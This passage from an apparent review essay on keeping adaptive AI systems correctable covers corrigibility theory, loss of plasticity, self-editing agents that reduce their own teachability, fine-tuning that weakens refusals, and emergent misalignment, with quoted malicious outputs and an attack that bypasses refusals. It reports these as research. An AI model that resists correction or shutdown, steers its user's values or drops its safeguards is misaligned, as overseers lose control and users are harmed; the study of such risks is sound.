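The guarantee for several rounds is more demanding still. It requires every safety margin to exceed

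2 × (sum of the weights, with the task's multiplied by its maximum value) × γ/(1 − γ)

where γ is how much the assistant values a reward one round later compared with the same reward now. The margin for caution is always smaller than the weight on caution, and the four safety weights together are more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below one ninth. With errors in learning, the limit on the probability of failure then grows about ninefold or more with each extra round. An assistant that plans a week's work would need a γ close to 1, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Hudson's robot, which considers only its present choice, has a γ of exactly zero, but its reward already contains a prediction of what will happen later.

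In 2025 Nayebi described the framework as implementable and the remaining problem as an ordinary machine learning problem, which depends on how well the data cover the possible situations and how good the evaluation is. The version published in 2026 adds that the framework is not a ready-to-use solution for current language models. Both descriptions seem fair, but adaptation makes the machine learning problem worse, because a system that keeps learning from one user's data may gradually move into situations where no one has checked its safety objectives.

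### A system that knows its user wants an off switch

Hudson and Nayebi add something to a system's goal so that learning won't erode its deference. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, thinks learning can support deference without such an addition. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) considers an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including her preference to be able to correct it. It turns off when she presses the button because that is what she wants. Its deference doesn't depend on uncertainty or on a carefully balanced reward.

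For a coffee machine, this would mean predicting how the owner would rate each action if someone described it to her. Even if she rated "serve strong coffee" highly, she would rate "ignore the stop key and serve strong coffee" poorly. The machine could therefore predict her taste in coffee with certainty and still stop when she pressed the key. *Should Robots be Obedient?* left out this preference for being obeyed, since its robots evaluated actions only by their features.

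Christiano argues that an agent doesn't need an especially accurate model of its overseer to predict that she wants the off button to work and doesn't want it to lie to her. A more capable agent should predict this better, so deference would grow with knowledge, whereas it shrinks in the off-switch game. This also avoids Yudkowsky's problem of fully updated deference, because an agent that has learned everything about its overseer has also learned that she wants to stay in control.

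Christiano contrasts an agent that wants to be corrected with one that pursues a person's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to them. If the latter gets her values slightly wrong, it has a reason to work against her. An agent that wants to be corrected has a reason to fix the error, because even a rough idea of her preferences includes her wish for the agent to understand them more accurately. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction" because an agent that starts close enough to corrigible tends to become more so and to build successors that are also corrigible.

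Christiano's argument depends on what the agent learns about. A coffee machine that sees only key presses, or a robot that compares pairs of risotto recipes, collects no evidence about off switches. Either could become extremely good at predicting a person's tastes without forming the belief Christiano relies on, that people would object if it disabled its switch. He also concedes that learned corrigible behaviour can fail wherever the learning fails, and suggests training the agent on deliberately difficult cases. His essay is informal and has no proof or experiment, but a designer can easily test the prediction it relies on by checking whether a system expects people to object when it disables a switch.

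### Armstrong's valet

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on corrigibility, objected that an agent can't stay fully corrigible without first working out what people truly value. In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), he imagines a valet whose ageing employer, a billionaire, wants to look through the family photo albums before he divides his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire won't have time for all of them, so the valet can change the will by choosing which pictures go on top. Even a representative selection might not be fair, because the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also likes flattery. The billionaire may also be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, which he remembers wrongly. The valet can't keep him in control without deciding which version of him should have it.

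In a harder case, the billionaire wants to give to charity, has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to teach him. What the valet emphasises will shape the billionaire's values. Armstrong doubts that a list of forbidden methods, such as threats and lies, would be enough, because a sufficiently persuasive AI could get the same result with an hour of pleasant conversation. The designer would have to judge the outcome against what the person ought to have ended up wanting. An AI that knew what that was could pursue it directly, so corrigibility would add little. Armstrong still considers weaker forms of corrigibility useful while people are working out how to build safe AI.

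Christiano replied in the comments that the concept needed a better definition, but that it could be about what the AI is trying to do. If someone asked him whether he wanted his AI to change his values without his knowledge, he would say no, however pleasant the conversation. He could also ask the AI what it was trying to achieve. If it admitted that it was trying to make him believe something, he could tell it to stop. If it lied, further questions would force it to deceive him in increasingly elaborate ways, which is a much more flagrant failure than a badly chosen photograph.

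Armstrong thought this was better than earlier versions, but objected that an AI can easily mislead people with true statements. The valet, for example, could truthfully say he was helping his employer write his will as well as possible. Another commenter described an AI that is always honest but has a slightly biased grasp of moral philosophy. Its user questions it, finds nothing wrong and comes away convinced of something false. Christiano, when asked, said the AI should answer to the user as she is now rather than as she was. The commenter pointed out that the AI can then shift the preferences that are supposed to keep it in check. Christiano accepted this and treated moral error as a separate problem of lower priority.

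Each of them seems right about a different kind of correction. A machine needs to know very little about its owner to predict that she wants the stop key to work, and Armstrong's examples don't undermine that. His examples matter more for a system that helps people decide what they want. As it adapts, it gets better at predicting both what its user would object to and what would persuade her. A coffee machine that suggests strong coffee every morning might obey every order and still, over a year, give its owner a taste for it that she wouldn't otherwise have had.

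### Whose correction, and whether it works

In the models behind utility indifference and Hudson's transformation, an update always takes effect, but in a neural network it may not. These designs therefore protect a system's willingness to be corrected, while the effect of the correction depends on the system's learning method.

Nayebi's design protects shutdown more than retraining. Its caution objective can include the aim of keeping the assistant's own objectives unchanged, to discourage it from altering them or getting people to do so. If the assistant finds a fault in its objectives and tells its supervisor, she will probably change them, which scores worse on that aim than doing nothing. The truthfulness objective doesn't require it to report the fault, because staying silent isn't lying. Christiano's agent would have a reason to report the fault, since its overseer would want to know.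 It would also have a reason to tell her if retraining hadn't worked, though it might not be able to do anything about it.

The designs also differ in what happens when the user and the supervisor disagree. Hudson's robot accepts any correction that comes through a designated channel. If a coffee machine's manufacturer controls that channel and sends an update that makes the machine reject other companies' coffee, the machine accepts it, even if it knows the update will annoy its owner. If unplugging the machine isn't a designated channel, the machine may have a reason to stop its owner from unplugging it, just as the agents on the grid were supposed to disable the undesignated tile. Hudson acknowledges that updates could serve narrow private interests, and suggests that regulation or oversight bodies could help decide who may send them. Nayebi's model includes only one person, so it doesn't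 specify whose approval the assistant should wait for.

Christiano's argument can work against a supervisor who isn't the user. An assistant that knows a teenager well may know that she doesn't want her parents to be able to restrict it. If it acts on her preferences, knowing her better gives it more reason to help her get around her parents. To stay correctable by the parents, it would have to act on their wishes instead, but nearly everything it learns comes from the teenager. A commenter on Christiano's essay raised a similar problem about an AI that enforces an agreement between two parties, since neither could trust it if the other could correct it. One reply proposed making the AI answer to a court, but conceded that somebody would have to work out how to set up the court.

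## Learners that correction no longer moves

After long training, a neural network can lose some of its ability to learn new things. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and it differs from forgetting, which is the loss of things the network has already learned.

The coffee machine that treated its user's tastes as fixed was slow to respond to correction, but enough correction did eventually change its behavior. If a network has lost plasticity, more of the same correction may never work.

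### Two thousand pairs of pictures

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, measured how far the decline can go. They trained the same network on a long series of small tasks made from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the network learned from 1,200 pictures to tell two kinds of thing apart, such as cats and houses, and was then tested on 200 new pictures. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score meant the network was getting worse at learning.

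On the early tasks, networks classified up to 88 percent of the new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, their scores had fallen close to or below those of a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixel values. The researchers varied how far each update moved the weights, and the networks lost substantial plasticity at every setting.

In another experiment, a network learned to recognise five classes of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100, while training continued on the earlier classes. At first it did better than a new network trained from scratch on the same pictures. After 40 classes it began to do worse, and by the end its accuracy was 5 percent lower. By then, a supervisor who had kept the training data would have done better to replace the network than to keep teaching it.

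The decline can occur even when the task stays the same. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by reinforcement on a floor with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt.

Many of the networks' units (the simple elements that pass signals to one another) had become dormant, meaning they were hardly ever active. Others had become near-copies of each other, and the weights had often grown large. Dohare and colleagues think that random initial weights give a network a useful variety of units, and that ordinary training gradually uses this variety up.

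### Replacing idle units

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding new variety. It trains the network in the ordinary way but also does the following after each update:

1. It scores every unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent updates.
2. It exempts units that are too new to have become useful.
3. At a very low rate, it replaces the unit with the lowest score. The replacement gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't affect the network's output until training finds a use for it.

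In the 100-class experiment, replacing one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. A penalty on large weights also worked well for the pairs of pictures. It pulls weights towards zero, whereas the regularisation suggested for the two factory robots would pull them towards their starting values.

The scoring rule may be a problem for safety. Dohare and colleagues averaged scores so that each update counts 1 percent less than the one after it. A unit that has been inactive for 500 updates therefore keeps less than 1 percent of its earlier score, and the method could replace it even if it matters in rare situations, such as an emergency stop. This is a conjecture, since the experiments covered only recognising pictures and walking. A designer could guard against this risk by including emergency stops regularly in the training.

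Dohare and colleagues warn that plasticity loss may not occur over only a few tasks. They also thought a systematic study of large language models was impossible at the time, because a single training run would cost millions of dollars.

### Learning Vietnamese

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested smaller language models of the same general design, with 5 million to 314 million parameters (weights), not counting those that encode the vocabulary. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, then repeated the cycle with new text. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly it improved, and discarded the copy.

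At first, practice with other languages made the larger models quicker to learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually became slower. Those with 5 million and 12 million parameters began to slow after the first cycle, and one with 83 million after the seventh. The slowdown was small enough that the choice of preceding language often hid it, because the models learned Vietnamese better just after English than just after Japanese.

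From these results the researchers fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training. By this formula, doubling a model's size delays the decline by about 77 percent, but a model of any size would eventually decline if trained long enough. The decline would start after 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 1 billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion. Meta has already trained a model of roughly that size, Llama-3-8B, on 15 trillion tokens. But a model with 7 billion parameters is more than 20 times larger than any tested, and the formula predicts only when the decline starts, so a model past that point might still learn almost as well as before.

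Three of the smaller models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages and also became slower to learn Vietnamese, so abrupt switches between languages weren't necessary for the slowdown either.

None of the internal signs that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured explained the decline. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95 percent of the units in one layer were dormant. The 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity, yet its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. *AltNet* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, points out that it is hard to determine directly whether a system has kept its plasticity as long as the cause of the loss is unknown. A supervisor will probably have to check by trying to teach the system something.

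### Models that change too easily

Long training can also make a language model harder to correct by making it fragile. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was initially better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After the researchers fine-tuned both to follow instructions, the longer-trained version scored up to 3 percent lower on following instructions and 2 percent lower on a test of science questions. They found no such reversal in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

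Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat this as loss of plasticity, and both results fit their formula. But Springer and colleagues propose a mechanism that is nearly the opposite of stiffness. When they added equal amounts of random noise to the weights of small models, the noise did more damage to models that had trained longer. Fine-tuning with a fixed step size also harmed the longer-trained models' general abilities more.

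Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute this fragility to the usual practice of taking smaller training steps towards the end of pretraining. Smaller steps let the model settle where its error rises steeply if the weights move. They describe overtrained models as more prone both to learn new things and to forget old ones. This account fits the noise experiment better than stiffness does, but it explains the lost abilities more easily than the lower score on following instructions, because the model was being taught to follow instructions.

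A supervisor may want to push harder when a model hardly responds to correction, but pushing a fragile model harder could fix one fault and create several others. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 billion parameters each and found that smaller training steps preserved more of their general abilities, even when the models fitted the new examples equally well. But Springer and colleagues found that steps small enough to prevent this loss can also be too small to teach the new task properly. They proved a version of this trade-off for a simple two-layer network, in which a penalty on moving away from the starting point delays the loss but leaves the network worse at the new task.

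### A specialist that reward hardly changes

Specialising in a narrow task can make a model stiff in a more familiar way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to imitate worked solutions to mathematics problems. One version went through the examples twice and the other 32 times:

| Before any training by reward | 2 passes | 32 passes |
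|---|---|---|
| Error on the training examples (loss) | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| New problems solved at the first attempt | 15.2% | 15.8% |
| Further problems solved with repeated attempts | 15.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Variety in the choice of next token (entropy) | 0.184 | 0.024 |

The heavily trained version was slightly better by the usual measure, success at the first attempt. Liu and colleagues then trained both versions by reinforcement learning. The heavily trained version improved less and its weights changed less, even though the computed corrections (the gradients) were larger.

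When correction no longer changes a model's behavior, a likely reason is that its answers vary too little. If a model gives the answer its supervisor wants once in 20 attempts, she can reward that answer about five times in 100 attempts. If further imitation training has reduced the rate to once in 10,000, she will probably have nothing to reward in those 100 attempts. Correction can therefore fail without the model resisting it.

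To restore the model's flexibility, Liu and colleagues averaged its weights with those of the original model, often in equal parts, and then reset the neurons most responsible for its overconfidence. Reinforcement learning worked better afterwards, and the model kept much of what it had learned from the examples. The method requires a copy of the original model, so a supervisor would need to save one before specialisation begins.

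### Systems that edit how they learn

In all these experiments, people chose how the network learned. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, a 2026 position paper by Charles Wang, Keir Dorchen and Peter Jin of Columbia University, is about agents that can change how they learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin argue that testing such an agent's current behavior isn't enough, because it may behave well and still have become impossible to correct. In their view, the agent should also remain teachable after any series of changes it is allowed to make to itself.

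Corrective leverage measures how much lasting, general change a fixed amount of correction produces. If an owner complains about three bitter cups, a coffee machine with high leverage changes how it brews in general, while one with low leverage might avoid bitterness only on the three settings that produced those cups.

The paper describes three changes that could raise an agent's performance while reducing this leverage. Suppose the coffee machine can rewrite its own software and scores points for serving quickly:

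- It may shrink what it can represent. Caffeine content doesn't affect speed, so the machine deletes it from its model of coffee. It then misreads complaints about caffeine, like the robot that lacked that feature from the start.
- It may reduce how strongly it responds to correction. If a complaint used to move its settings 10 percent of the way to what she wanted, and the machine halves that weight five times because complaints slow it down, a complaint now moves them 0.3 percent.
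- It may narrow which changes to itself it accepts. If it rejects any edit that would make it slower, it will also reject the edit that would restore the weight on complaints.

The machine could do all this without hostility towards its owner. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that an agent may still have an incentive to become less teachable whenever correction lowers its score, though they haven't observed this in a deployed system. This resembles the default incentive to resist that Soares and colleagues described, except that the agent changes its learning process rather than interfering with its off switch.

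### What the theorem covers

The formal basis is an earlier paper, *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, in which Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) describe a "utility–learning tension", the risk that edits which raise an agent's score will undermine its ability to learn. They consider a learner that may enlarge the family of rules it chooses from. A family's capacity, or VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way.

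Suppose the coffee machine has to learn which temperatures its owner likes, and its rules divide the temperature range into "good" and "bad" intervals. If the rules allow only one dividing point, a few corrections locate it fairly well. If they allow ten or more, the machine can fit any answers its owner gives at ten temperatures and still predict either answer at an eleventh. It can therefore comply with every correction it has received without learning anything reliable about the next temperature.

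Their Theorem 1 shows that a self-editing learner keeps its general guarantee of learning from enough examples if and only if the full set of rules it could ever reach has limited capacity. Below that limit, doubling the capacity roughly doubles the number of examples needed for the same guarantee. A learner that keeps enlarging its set of rules can therefore come to need more corrections than any fixed supply contains.

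To prevent this, Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates. An edit must improve results on separate test data by more than chance could explain, and it must keep the learner within a family whose capacity the designer capped in advance. With high probability, every accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least a chosen margin. If the error starts at 30 percent, the lowest error possible within the family is 10 percent, and the margin is 2 points, the learner can accept at most ten edits.

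The theorem is sound, but it supports less of the later argument than it may appear to. It concerns capacity that grows without limit, whereas the coffee machine's three edits made it forget, ignore or reject things. Suppose the machine edits itself until its only rule is "always serve strong". A family with one rule has the lowest possible capacity, so it meets the theorem's condition. But the theorem guarantees only a result close to the best rule in the family, which the machine already has, even though nobody could teach it to serve anything else.

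The proof that an agent would actually destroy its own ability to learn assumes that the agent gets a bonus for greater capacity. All the guarantees also assume that examples come from a fixed source, so they don't cover an owner whose taste changes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn far better than this kind of worst-case theory predicts.

### A small test of corrective leverage

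*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* includes a small experiment on artificial data. One learner stopped training when its steps added up to a set limit, and another carried on to more than twice that total. The researchers then gave both the same limited correction and measured the improvement on similar cases they had held back:

| | Stopped at the limit | Carried on |
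|---|---|---|
| Total step size | 2.40 | 5.76 |
| Accuracy on familiar data | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.915 ± 0.005 |
| Accuracy on shifted data | 0.369 ± 0.058 | 0.370 ± 0.053 |
| Generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss) | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Gain from the correction | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |
| Gain per unit of change in the weights | 0.080 ± 0.052 | 0.061 ± 0.039 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the generalisation gap nearly doubled and the gain from correction fell by about 12 percent. A learner that had only just passed the limit was in between, with a gain of 0.0047. The averages therefore move in the predicted direction.

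This could easily be chance, because the spreads overlap widely. The gain fell by 0.0006, less than a fifth of either spread, and even the rise in the generalisation gap is smaller than the spreads around it. The researchers decided when each learner would stop, so neither learner edited itself. Wang and his co-authors call the experiment a toy and don't claim that it validates their argument for large systems. It illustrates what a loss of leverage would look like, but the mathematics model that practised 32 times is better evidence that a learner can look slightly more competent while becoming harder to improve.

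### Keeping room for correction

The position paper proposes several safeguards, which it hasn't tested:

- A minimum level of corrective leverage. The system rejects any edit to itself that would take it below this level, however much the edit would raise its performance.
- Capacity reserved for correction. This could be a small set of extra weights that only the supervisor's training can change, so that ordinary use never fills it.
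- Regular correction tests. The supervisor applies a fixed batch of corrections and measures how much the system changes, or checks whether it can unlearn a particular behaviour from a set number of examples.
- A gate the system can't edit. Software outside the agent, a person or the hardware itself decides which edits go through.

The minimum level would stop the coffee machine from reducing itself to one rule, which a cap on capacity can't do. But it depends on the correction tests, which may be noisy. In the toy experiment, the spread in the gain was more than three quarters as large as the gain. With that much noise, a single test could easily pass a learner that should fail, so the supervisor would need to repeat it many times.

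The Vietnamese exercise is a good model for such a test, since it gave a copy of the system a fixed amount of teaching, measured the result and left the original unchanged. But a system that learns a new language easily might still have a particular habit that is hard to correct, so the supervisor would have to test the kinds of correction she expects to need. She would also have to measure the effect on cases outside the batch, because otherwise a machine that had patched only the three settings from the owner's complaints would pass.

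The gate is probably the hardest part to get right. An agent that can edit the gate may loosen it as soon as it gets in the way, and a second gate to protect the first would need protection too. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem. Keeping the gate outside the agent, much as Carey wanted shutdown to depend on a small separate module, at least lets engineers inspect it.

A practical objection is that plasticity lowers performance. The position paper accepts this but argues that high-stakes systems should keep some correctability in reserve anyway. How much performance they would lose depends on the method. Continual backpropagation improved performance over a long series of tasks, doing best of all the methods on the pairs of pictures. But the penalty on large weights kept the walking robot's weights so small that it couldn't settle on a good way of walking. *AltNet*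 reports that resetting parts of a reinforcement learner can significantly lower performance, because an untrained network may be choosing the actions for a while.

If the user and the supervisor are different people, the user gets a slower or less capable system every day, while the supervisor gets a better chance of correcting it on the rare occasions when she needs to. A company that competes for users therefore has a reason to keep the reserve small unless its customers or a regulator ask to see correction test results.

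## A language model fine-tuned for one job

Suppose an insurer in the Faroe Islands wants an assistant that answers customers' questions from its policy documents. Faroese has about 70,000 speakers, and general language models are trained on little Faroese text. The insurer downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on its records, which pair past questions with the passages that answered them.

The gain can be large. The model that Kaczér and colleagues taught to answer questions in Faroese went from 0 percent correct to the 41.6 percent given above. It had to find each answer in a given text, and only exact matches counted, so some of the gain may have come from learning what form an answer should take. Even so, a gain this large would turn an assistant the insurer can't use into one that might save its staff some work.

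The developer had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. The insurer doesn't want to change that, and its records contain nothing dangerous. But fine-tuning can alter the weights that produce the refusals. Once the insurer has its own copy, it is both user and supervisor, and the refusals are nearly all that remains of the developer's influence.

### Harmless records and weaker refusals

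Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that training a model on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken its safeguards, though harmful data weakens them more. They concluded that a customer's fine-tuning may undo even flawless safety training.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the effect in newer models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on everyday instructions. They trained all the weights in some runs and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) in others, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added module.

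| | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests, all weights trained | 6% | 75% | 71% |
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests, module only | 6% | 2% | 45% |
| General knowledge score, all weights trained | 69% | 55% | 28% |
| General knowledge score, module only | 69% | 68% | 65% |

Carefully selecting the harmless examples helped only a little. When the researchers picked the hundred that conflicted least with refusing, the fully trained model still gave unsafe answers to 53 to 67 percent of harmful requests, depending on how they measured conflict.

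The 75 percent figure probably overstates the danger to a careful company. General knowledge fell by 14 points after a hundred examples, although Guo and colleagues describe the loss of other abilities as mild. After 5,000 examples, it was close to the 25 percent that guessing would score on a four-choice test. A company that tested anything besides its own task would notice that its model was broken. The module-only version is more worrying in practice, because after 5,000 examples it had lost only 3 points of general knowledge but answered 45 percent of harmful requests.

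A simple check can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a medical version of Llama 2, an older model. It refused all 100 plainly harmful requests, but an automated attack that searches for ways around refusals succeeded 31 percent of the time.

### Misalignment that spreads

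In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect, in work that later appeared in *Nature*. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), Betley's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. Control models trained on matched data did not show it, and the effect was weaker in an open model, according to *emergent misalignment and realignment*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong.

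Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to models trained on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Models trained on good advice about the same subjects stayed well behaved.

The effect also occurs in small open models. Kaczér and colleagues ran the medical experiment described above and three others on a model with 7 billion parameters. Each experiment had a control trained on sound answers. Before any fine-tuning, 0.1 percent of the model's general answers were misaligned.

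| Field of the training examples | Misaligned general answers after harmful examples | Misaligned general answers after sound examples |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Law | 25.3% | 0.3% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| Security | 26.3% | 0.1% |

An insurer may train its assistant on some bad answers by accident, because some of its records may be wrong. When Wang and colleagues trained models on a mix of good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once about 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. They warn that these figures aren't safe limits, since other researchers have changed a model's behaviour with much less bad data.

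Results for ordinary human writing are mixed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on answers from an online chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment from human-written data only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or fine-tuning had made it slightly incoherent. Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment usually grew as a model fitted its narrow data better. Changing the training schedule didn't produce a model that learned the bad material equally well but behaved much better elsewhere.

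A test for weakened refusals may miss emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that emergently misaligned models give harmful answers to harmless questions, while their handling of harmful requests stays largely the same. The insurer would need to test the model on both harmless and harmful requests.

A single score can also hide what kind of misalignment a model has. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. The test leaves out questions from the field of the training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice is expected to give more of it. It also checks whether the model has simply become less competent. Across eight open models and 13 training sets, models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate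 could misbehave in different ways. Matched control models stayed near zero, so the test questions weren't provoking the bad answers.

### Why narrow training spreads

Wang and colleagues argue that a model can learn to give bad advice by acting like a bad character from its original training text, which would explain why it then behaves badly in other matters too. They examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features. One feature, which normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, became more active after training on bad advice. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them.

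In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) got similar results in four open models and traced the features to web pages about villains, domination and harmful acts. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other features become less active during the harmful training, and that strengthening some of them can restore good behaviour.

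Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They could predict which questions would draw harmful answers by examining the model before fine-tuning. The further a question was from the training examples in the model's internal representation, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Models told to act as an evil character did not show this pattern. Changing the format of the examples, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average.

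These accounts may be compatible, since a model could adopt a bad character more easily on questions that resemble its training data. Li and colleagues' result is more useful to a company because it shows where to test first. Unfortunately, the questions closest to the insurer's records are also those its customers are most likely to ask.

### Undone corrections and new ones

Fine-tuning that weakens refusals undoes an earlier correction, but experiments on repair suggest that the model still accepts new ones readily. After fine-tuning on the hundred harmless examples, Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring unsafe answers back to 0 percent. After the 5,000, they needed 50. In one version of Llama, starting the model's reply with an apology was enough to reduce unsafe answers from 86 to 35 percent. Inside the network, the signal to refuse had survived, but the signal to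 comply had become stronger.

Results from other methods also suggest that much of the original safety training survives. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes using one well-chosen safety example to repair models trained on 100 harmful ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports bringing task-tuned models close to their original level of safety while keeping them useful. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports recovering the original model's pattern of responses to harmful requests almost exactly.

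Chhabra and colleagues repaired the fine-tuned model without further training. They measured how the original model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests, then built that difference into the fine-tuned model's weights. A simplified version of the method cut the automated attack's success rate on the medical model from 31 to 4 percent. Like the weight-averaging described above, this repair requires a saved copy of the original model.

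Emergent misalignment also seems easy to reverse, with some exceptions. Wang and colleagues gave a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. Good health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 percent misaligned. But the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the unrelated examples had mostly stopped the misalignment from spreading without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code.

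Wang and colleagues found similar levels of emergent misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the loss of earlier safety training doesn't fully explain it. A supervisor who restores the developer's refusals may therefore still need to correct a fault the model learned during fine-tuning.

Rao and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about quick repairs. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and it didn't return during the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid repair disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. They used one base model, so this doesn't overturn the other results, but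 anyone testing a repair should check for the same difference in length.

Some remedies may also hide misalignment. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which treated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a question contained cues from the original training. The insurer should therefore include questions that look like its own records when it tests a repaired model.

Further training can readily correct these models, unlike the networks that had lost plasticity. But almost any training can change them, including training that nobody meant as a correction. After Guo and colleagues trained one version of Llama on about 10,000 extra safety examples, fine-tuning it on a hundred harmless examples still raised its rate of unsafe answers from 0 to 60 percent. The insurer's next update to its assistant may therefore undo even a successful correction.

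### The case for specialised systems

This does not show that specialised systems are dangerous. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue that these systems are easier to specify, test and contain than general ones. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many tasks, and specialised if it offers only a few well-defined ones.

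Their argument draws on how engineers divide complex software into modules with clearly defined functions, so that they can test each one separately. Because SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, does only one thing, researchers have been able to study it thoroughly. A module with one job also needs few permissions, which limits the damage it can do if it is faulty or someone hacks it.

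El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue that general models are harder to secure. Developers train them on huge and varied collections of text, where malicious material is difficult to spot, and longer inputs give attackers more room to manipulate the model. General training does have a statistical advantage, because estimates that draw on several datasets can be more accurate than estimates made from each dataset separately. The insurer relies on a similar advantage when it starts from a general model, since it probably has too few Faroese records to train one from scratch.

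But fine-tuning doesn't make a model specialised in this sense. The insurer's assistant is better at one task, but it has as many parameters as before and will still attempt a poem, a diagnosis or a computer program if a customer asks. The developer also tested the model's safety before the insurer changed its weights, so the results may not apply to the insurer's version. The insurer can therefore end up with the risks of adapted weights and few of the benefits of a narrow system.

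Getting those benefits requires restricting what the system around the model can do. Since the assistant's job is to find answers in policy documents, ordinary software could check that every reply appears word for word in the customer's policy and block anything else. If an emergently misaligned model recommended robbing a bank, the filter would block the reply because it wouldn't appear in the policy. The model could still choose the wrong clause, but that is a much smaller failure, and staff can test for it. The filter also works the same way after every round of fine-tuning.

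Some jobs are harder to check. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that tasks like translation and drafting emails are extremely hard to specify. If the insurer wanted the assistant to write sympathetic letters about rejected claims, it couldn't check their sympathy against a policy document, and it would depend much more on how the model behaves. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also warn against adapting a tool so closely to one setting that it works badly in any other.

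### What the remedies gain and lose

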